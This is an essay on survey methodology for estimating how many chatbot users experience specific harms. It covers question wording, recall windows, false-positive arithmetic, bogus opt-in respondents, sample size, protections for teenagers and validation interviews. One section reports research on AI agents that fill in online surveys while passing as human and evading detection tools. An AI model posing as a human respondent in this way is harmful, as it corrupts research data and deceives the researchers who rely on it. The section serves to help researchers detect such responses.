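To set a cut-off, researchers need another way to tell who has the problem. *Problematic Internet Use and Psychological Distress in High School Students* used a scale with no agreed cut-off, so the researchers used behavioural criteria to divide the students into moderate and problematic users, then looked for the score that best separated the two groups. A score of 15.5 out of 44 separated them perfectly. Real problems rarely divide people so cleanly, and the most likely explanation is that the criteria and the scale measured almost the same thing.

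Research on khat, a leaf chewed as a stimulant, offers a better model. *Criterion Validity of the Problematic Khat Use Screening Tool (PKUST-17) in Ethiopia* aimed to set a cut-off score for the scale, using the criteria for stimulant use disorder in the American psychiatric manual. The team had built the scale from local research and interviews, because the signs of problematic alcohol or cannabis use may not apply to khat.

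Chatbot researchers have no equivalent standard, since neither of the main diagnostic manuals recognises a chatbot disorder. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale*, tested a scale on 19,484 Chinese pupils who had used generative AI. A sample this large can show precisely whether the items measure the same thing, but not which score means that a pupil needs help. Clinicians could begin to find that out by interviewing some of the pupils about sleep, schoolwork and friendships without knowing their scores.

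## How to design a survey of chatbot harm

Many of the errors in the earlier disputes came from choices researchers made before anyone answered a question. A team that wants to find out how many American adults have had specific bad experiences with chatbots, and what followed, can easily avoid most of those errors when it designs the survey. False answers are harder to deal with because careful wording doesn't remove them.

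### The base and the recall window

Every percentage should have the same base, such as adults who used a chatbot in the last 30 days. A mismatched base nearly doubled Instagram's figure for unwanted advances.

Matching the base to the recall window also brings in some of the former users whom Pew's "ever use" question misses. A 30-day base includes a person who gave up chatbots last week, for example. The results will still miss some lasting damage, because the base excludes anyone who stopped in the spring and is still paying off a debt from a chatbot's advice.

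A 30-day window is a compromise, because people remember a week better than a month but are less likely to have had a rare experience in a week. Misdating events by up to ten days would also inflate a 30-day count by only about a third, far less than it would inflate a 7-day count. A 7-day window is better for minor experiences that people soon forget, such as a wrong answer that wasted ten minutes.

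Respondents also need a way to report older events, as the extra answer option in Meta's TRIPS survey allows. If the team uses a standing panel, it can interview the same people a month apart and use the first interview as the start of the window.

### Sample questions

| Question | Answers | Problem it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "In the last 30 days, have you used an AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude or Character.ai? Please don't count smart speakers or the AI summaries above search results." | Yes / Not in the last 30 days / Never / Not sure | An unclear base |
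| 2. "Which of these have you used in the last 30 days?" (a list of chatbots, one of which does not exist) | Yes or no for each | Careless or bogus respondents |
| 3. "Have any of these things happened to you?" (the list below) | Yes, in the last 30 days / Yes, but only before that / No / Prefer not to say | Vague labels and misdated events |
| 4. "How many times did it happen in the last 30 days?" | Once / Two or three times / Four times or more | A hidden frequency cut-off |
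| 5. "How upset or worried were you?" | Not at all / A little / Very / Extremely | Treating exposure as harm |
| 6. "Did any of these happen afterwards?" (needed medical care, lost money, missed work or school, stopped speaking to someone) | Yes or no for each | Treating exposure as harm |
| 7. "Have any of these things happened to someone you know well?" | Same as question 3 | The "you or a friend" problem |

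The list for question 3 could contain these items, in random order:

- "A chatbot sent you a sexual message or picture that you did not want."
- "A chatbot encouraged you to hurt yourself."
- "You followed a chatbot's advice about your health, and the advice turned out to be wrong."
- "You followed a chatbot's advice about money, and the advice turned out to be wrong."
- "You tried to spend less time with a chatbot and could not."
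- "You lost a night's sleep because you kept talking to a chatbot."

None of the questions contains the word "harm". Ybarra's experiments showed how much a single label can change the answers, and people probably disagree about "harm" at least as much as about "bullying". The questions also leave out motive.

Respondents should complete the whole list before they see any follow-up questions. Otherwise they will learn that each "yes" brings three more questions, and some will start saying "no" to finish sooner.

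The team should write down its cut-off for harm before it sees any data. It could count a case when someone reports an event in the last 30 days and at least one of the consequences in question 6. A single event is enough to count, although question 4 records repetition. The team could also publish exposure and distress as separate figures. A parallel list of benefits would stop readers from treating the results as a judgment of chatbots as a whole.

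Accidental "yes" answers add up across a list of items, so the team should publish the result for each item separately and avoid a headline figure for the share of users with "any bad experience", such as Instagram's 51%.

### A second wording for part of the sample

The team should give a random fifth of the users a different version of question 3, such as "In the last 30 days, has an AI chatbot harmed you in any way?", and keep the rest of the survey the same. If 1% report harm on the list and 4% on the single question, the team should publish both figures so readers can see how much the estimate depends on the wording.

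In a survey of 9,100 users, about 1,800 would get the alternative. If both rates are near 1%, a difference of less than about 0.6 percentage points could be due to chance. The survey would still be precise enough to detect gaps as large as those between the bullying questionnaires.

### False "yes" answers

Even with good wording, some people without an experience will report it, and some people with it won't. The rate that a survey produces is therefore

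observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

The first term covers people who had the experience and reported it, and the second covers people who said "yes" without having had it.

Suppose 10,000 users answer, and 50 of them (0.5%) have had the experience. With a sensitivity of 90%, 45 of the 50 say "yes". With a specificity of 99%, about 100 of the other 9,950 also say "yes". The observed rate is about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate, and about 69% of the "yes" answers are false.

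The same question behaves differently when the experience is common:

| True rate | Observed rate | Share of "yes" answers that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.4% | 69% |
| 2% | 2.8% | 35% |
| 9% | 9.0% | 10% |
| 20% | 18.8% | 4% |

At a true rate of about 9%, the false "yes" answers and the false "no" answers cancel out. The survey overestimates rates below that and underestimates rates above it. A question that works well for measuring name-calling among teenagers can therefore badly overestimate the rate of a rare crisis among chatbot users.

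In principle the team could reverse the formula:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

When an experience is rare, the estimate of its true rate is very sensitive to the survey question's specificity, the share of people without the experience who correctly answer no. With an observed rate of 1.4%, a specificity of 99.3% implies a true rate of about 0.8%, while a specificity of 98.7% implies about 0.2%. Few researchers know a question's specificity that precisely.

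### The argument over defensive gun use

Criminologists argued over this problem in the 1990s, when they tried to count how often Americans use guns in self-defence. Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz telephoned nearly 5,000 adults and estimated about 2.5 million uses a year, while estimates from the federal crime survey were about 116,000.

David Hemenway, a public health researcher, argued that Kleck and Gertz's estimate of defensive gun use was a huge overestimate. The National Academies, in *The Use of Firearms to Defend Against Criminals*, illustrate his reasoning with a sample of 1,000 people in which 10 have really used a gun defensively. Only those 10 can wrongly say "no", but the other 990 can wrongly say "yes". Hemenway also compared the survey's results with other data. If the results were right, people had used guns defensively in every burglary of an occupied home.

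*Defensive Gun Uses*, an analysis of another national telephone survey, points out that a few false reports can produce a large overestimate even if everyone who actually used a gun in self-defense conceals it. In the chatbot example, if all 50 affected users said "no", the 100 false "yes" answers would still give a rate of 1%, twice the true rate.

Kleck and Gertz (1997), in *The Illegitimacy of One-Sided Speculation*, replied that every survey has false positives, and that what matters is the balance between them and false negatives. Hemenway had not measured the false negatives. They thought there were many, because people who use a gun in self-defence often possess it illegally and have a reason to hide the incident. Inventing an incident was also harder than hiding one, because it took as many as 19 consistent answers rather than a simple "no". As for the burglaries, only about 40 of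 the reported incidents involved one, too few for a reliable estimate.

The National Academies concluded that nobody had a factual basis for saying which kind of error was larger. They noted that when researchers checked arrestees' answers about illegal drug use, false denials far outnumbered false admissions, even though drug use was fairly rare. So the rarity of a behavior doesn't by itself prove that a survey overestimates it.

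Part of the gap came from a filter question. The federal survey asked about self-defence only if respondents had first reported a crime, much as the School Crime Supplement asks about online bullying only if students have first reported bullying at school. When researchers put both sets of questions to the same 3,006 people, in random order, the federal questions produced about a third as many reports, a large difference but far smaller than the original gap.

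Hemenway's arithmetic was right, but as Kleck and Gertz argued, it doesn't show whether false "yes" answers or false "no" answers dominate in a particular survey. For chatbots, the balance could differ from item to item. People may hide a sexual conversation out of shame, but they have little reason to hide bad tax advice. Detailed follow-up questions make it harder to invent an event, but they won't catch someone who mistakenly places a real event from last year in the last month. The team therefore has to check some of both the "yes" and the "no" answers.

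### Bogus respondents in opt-in panels

A specificity of 99% is optimistic for an opt-in panel. In November 2024, Pew surveyed 11,114 American adults from opt-in panels and asked about things that almost nobody has done. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports that 10% said they had visited the International Space Station and 6% said they used a social media platform that Pew had made up. If 10% of unaffected users gave false answers about a chatbot harm with a true rate of 0.5%, the observed rate would be about 10%, and about 96% of the "yes" answers would be false.

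Most of these people are trying to finish quickly and collect a reward. They often say "yes" because it may qualify them for more surveys, and many claim to be young or Hispanic, groups that researchers find hard to recruit. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a 2023 poll in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked its probability sample the same question a few weeks later, and 3% agreed. According to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024), the 20% result had made international news.

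A few percentage points of fraudulent responses can also create a false trend. In 2025 the Bible Society published a YouGov survey that put monthly churchgoing in England and Wales at 12%, up from 8% in 2018. Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* explains that YouGov failed to apply some of its fraud checks properly, and that fraudulent respondents shifted the key result by a few points. A probability survey cited by Pew Research Center found no rise among adults under 35, of whom 8% were Christian churchgoers in 2018 and 6% in 2024.

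Mercer tested three remedies on the 2024 sample. The first was to remove anyone who said "yes" to a trap question about an impossible experience. The second was a commercial system that screens people before a survey begins. The third was to keep only people whose name and address matched a voter file, a database of registered voters.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter file |
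|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average effect of putting an answer first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

Trap questions did about as well as prescreening and removed far fewer people. Matching respondents to the voter file made the data worse because it removed everyone who declined to share contact details, and most of them were genuine respondents. Only 3% of those who declined said "yes" to nearly everything, compared with 12% of those who agreed to share them.

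None of the remedies gave a clean sample, and Mercer could not tell how many genuine respondents each one removed. For a rare harm, the team needs a probability sample. In an earlier comparison that Mercer cites, 8% of opt-in respondents answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 questions, while only 1% to 2% did in probability panels.

Even in a random sample, some people will give joke answers, especially teenagers. In a large American study in the 1990s, nearly all the pupils who claimed on a school questionnaire to have an artificial limb turned out not to have one when interviewers visited them at home. The invented chatbot in question 2 will catch some of the people who are joking. The share who claim to use it also gives a rough estimate of the survey's false-positive rate, although the rate may be higher or lower for the real items.

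### Answers written by AI

Survey fraud no longer requires a person to answer the questions. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, described an AI agent that completes online surveys. Its answers were coherent and got past nearly all detection methods, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) warns that checks designed to catch inattentive people may no longer distinguish people from machines.

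Researchers disagree about how often people use AI to answer surveys in practice. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish between a person who gets help from a chatbot, a person who gives an AI agent a survey link, and an agent that runs its own account on a panel. They argue that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey from a link, and that to work at scale it would also have to keep up a false identity on platforms that track accounts over time. One of the five researchers works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey respondents, and another used to advise it.

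Prolific also funded a study of 13 suppliers of survey respondents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detection tool flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers, but about 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In an earlier test, the tool flagged none of 124 surveys completed by people. But a tool that wrongly flags 2% of people would pass that test about one time in twelve, so the flags at the 12 suppliers could all be false alarms. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the tool.

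In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) suspected 84% of respondents on Mechanical Turk of using AI, against 8% on Prolific. They counted people who repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted using AI, which is a broader category than surveys completed entirely by a chatbot.

Xu and Malkin also tested ways to stop respondents from using AI, with about 50 people in each group. On Prolific, suspected AI use fell from 8% to zero when they asked people not to use it, a difference of only four people. On Mechanical Turk they blocked copying and pasting, but by their estimate at least 27.5% still used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. They recommend recording keystrokes and asking directly about AI use.

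AI-generated survey responses are getting harder to detect. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that existing text detectors easily spot simple AI answers but do little better than chance against agents that imitate a whole respondent. Combining several traces of the agents' behaviour worked better, although targeted prompting can remove any single trace.

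Heavy chatbot users may be the most likely to ask a chatbot for help with the questionnaire, so removing everyone who does could remove some of the people the team most wants to study. Keeping them is also risky, because Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users were more likely than others to say they had operated a drone, which suggests that they may over-report uncommon experiences in general. The team should publish the results with and without these respondents.

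Random recruitment again gives the best protection against bogus respondents. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* calculates that someone running five AI accounts on opt-in panels could make $30,000 a month from surveys that pay $1 each. A member of Pew's panel has one account, gets fewer than two surveys a month and would earn about $22 a month. Human fraud may still be the larger problem on opt-in panels. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes a researcher who found that people abroad who know little English and answer surveys for money can look like bots.

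### How many people to ask

For a simple random sample, the number of people needed to estimate a rate *p* to within *d*, with 95% confidence, is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*².

If the rate of harm is 1% and the team wants a margin of error of 0.25 percentage points, it needs to survey about 6,100 chatbot users (1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0025²).

Real samples are less precise than this, mainly because researchers have to weight the answers. The design effect is the factor by which the sample has to grow to compensate. In Pew's February 2026 survey, according to Gottfried and colleagues, the 127 respondents who had heard nothing about AI gave only as much precision as 97 would in a simple random sample, a design effect of about 1.3. With a more cautious value of 1.5, the team needs about 9,100 users. If 49% of adults use chatbots, it has to survey about 18,600 adults to find that many.

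| Margin around a rate of 1% | Users, simple random sample | Users, design effect of 1.5 | Adults, if 49% are users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± 0.5 points | 1,500 | 2,300 | 4,700 |
| ± 0.25 points | 6,100 | 9,100 | 18,600 |
| ± 0.1 points | 38,000 | 57,000 | 116,000 |

Giving a fifth of the users the alternative wording leaves fewer for the main one. To keep the margin on the main wording at 0.25 points, the team would need to raise the sample to about 11,400 users, or 23,300 adults if 49% of them use chatbots. But Pew's 49% covers people who "ever use" a chatbot, and fewer will have used one in the last 30 days, so the team would need still more adults.

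These margins account only for random sampling error. In the earlier example, a survey of a million users would still give an estimate of about 1.4% when the true rate was 0.5%. Once a survey is large enough, money is better spent on checking answers than on collecting more.

### Young people and distressing questions

Teenagers need a separate sample and a shorter questionnaire. The team also needs to decide whether to ask parents for permission. If it does, it may lose the teenagers whose parents would object to the topic, and some of the others will answer less freely because a parent knows about the survey.

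An ethics board can sometimes waive parental permission. Ybarra and colleagues obtained a waiver for their two bullying surveys and asked the young people for assent, which 95% gave in one survey and 97% in the other. A board may be less willing to waive permission for questions about sexual messages and self-harm. If the board refuses, the team should publish how many parents said no, and let teenagers answer on their own phones, with answer options that reveal little to someone looking over their shoulder.

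Adults and teenagers should be able to skip any question. The results should list "prefer not to say" separately, because counting it as "no" would hide the people most reluctant to answer. The team should show everyone helpline details at the end. If only people who reported self-harm saw them, anyone looking at the screen could tell what they had answered.

The team must also decide beforehand what to do if someone appears to be in danger. In an anonymous survey, it can do little more than offer information. If it knows who the respondents are, it needs trained staff who can respond quickly, and before the survey starts it must tell teenagers when it would have to break confidentiality.

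### Checking the answers

If about 131 of 9,100 users (1.4%) say "yes" to an item, the team should try to interview all of them within a couple of weeks, ask what happened, and have two people judge each account by a written rule. If the interviewers reach 90 people and confirm 28 cases, the positive predictive value is about 31%, plus or minus roughly 10 points. Interviews correct the estimate more directly than a guess at the item's specificity.

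False "no" answers are much harder to find. In the same example, nearly 9,000 people would answer "no", and only four or five of them would be affected. Interviewing 200 of them at random would probably find none. The team could concentrate on people more likely to be affected, such as those who chose "prefer not to say" or who use chatbots for hours a day. It could also give the questionnaire to people with documented cases, recruited through clinics or complaints. If 45 out of 50 said "yes", the sensitivity would be about 90%, with a plausible range of 78% to 97%. People who have already sought help may be more willing than others to report a problem, so the true figure is probably lower.

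The team can use chat logs to confirm what a chatbot wrote, but rarely what the user did next. It could ask people who reported an event to share the relevant conversation, and ask a random sample of those who reported nothing to share a week of conversations. Some people will have deleted the conversation, and others will refuse because it contains secrets about their family or friends. In the trial of giving up AI assistants, about half the participants shared their ChatGPT records.

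People who agree to share logs may also differ from those who refuse, sometimes in unexpected ways. In Mercer's opt-in sample, people willing to give their name and address were less trustworthy than those who weren't. The team should compare the survey answers of people who shared their logs with those of people who didn't.

### What to publish

Pew's report on its February survey is a good model for reporting sampling details. It gives the number of people invited, the number who never logged on or could not be reached (584), the number removed for poor-quality answers (seven) and the payments offered ($5 to $15). *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* recommends a minimum reporting checklist for online studies vulnerable to AI-generated answers. A report on chatbot harm could use the template below, which contains invented results for one item.

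| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Population and base | US adults; 9,100 who used a chatbot in the last 30 days |
| Exact wording and window | "You followed a chatbot's advice about your health, and the advice turned out to be wrong"; last 30 days |
| Cut-off | One event, followed by at least one listed consequence |
| Count and rate | 131 users, 1.4% (1.1% to 1.7%) |
| Rate among all adults | 0.7% |
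| Rate on the alternative wording | 3.8% |
| Users who chose "before that" or "prefer not to say" | 2.6% and 0.9% |
| Users who claimed to use the invented chatbot | 0.4% |
| Respondents removed, and the rate with them included | 31 people; 1.6% |
| Interviews | 90 of 131 completed, 28 cases confirmed |
| Corrected rate | About 0.5% (0.3% to 0.7%) |
| Recruitment, response rate, payment and funder | In full |

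The corrected rate is 1.4% times the share of confirmed cases, divided by a sensitivity of 90%. This calculation assumes that people who refused an interview were like those who accepted. The headline should give the corrected rate and its base together, for example "about 1 in 200 recent chatbot users".

### Cheaper designs

The full design would require about $205,000 in payments to respondents, since it surveys 18,600 adults and members of Pew's panel receive an average of $11 per survey. Staff, recruitment and interviews would add to that. The team could halve the payments by adding question 1 to a survey that the panel is running anyway, then inviting only the 9,100 users.

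It could also add two or three items to an existing probability survey. Pew's February sample included 2,605 chatbot users, enough to measure a rate of 1% to within about 0.4 points. That would distinguish a harm that affects 1% of users from one that affects 3%, which may be all a legislator needs. But at a rate of 1%, only about 26 people would answer "yes", so the interviews could give only a rough idea of how many of those answers were true.

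A wording experiment is even cheaper because it doesn't need a probability sample. Bogus respondents do less damage, since random assignment spreads them evenly between the forms, but they can hide the effect's relative size. If the true answers give 1% on one form and 3% on the other, and a further 10% of respondents say "yes" to everything, the results will be about 11% and 13%. The two-point gap is roughly right, but the threefold difference is no longer visible.

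The most sensible order is to start with the wording experiment and trial interviews of people who have documented cases, then add the best items to an existing survey. Paying to survey 18,600 adults makes sense only if those steps show that most "yes" answers are true, and if a decision depends on whether the rate is nearer 0.75% or 1.25%.
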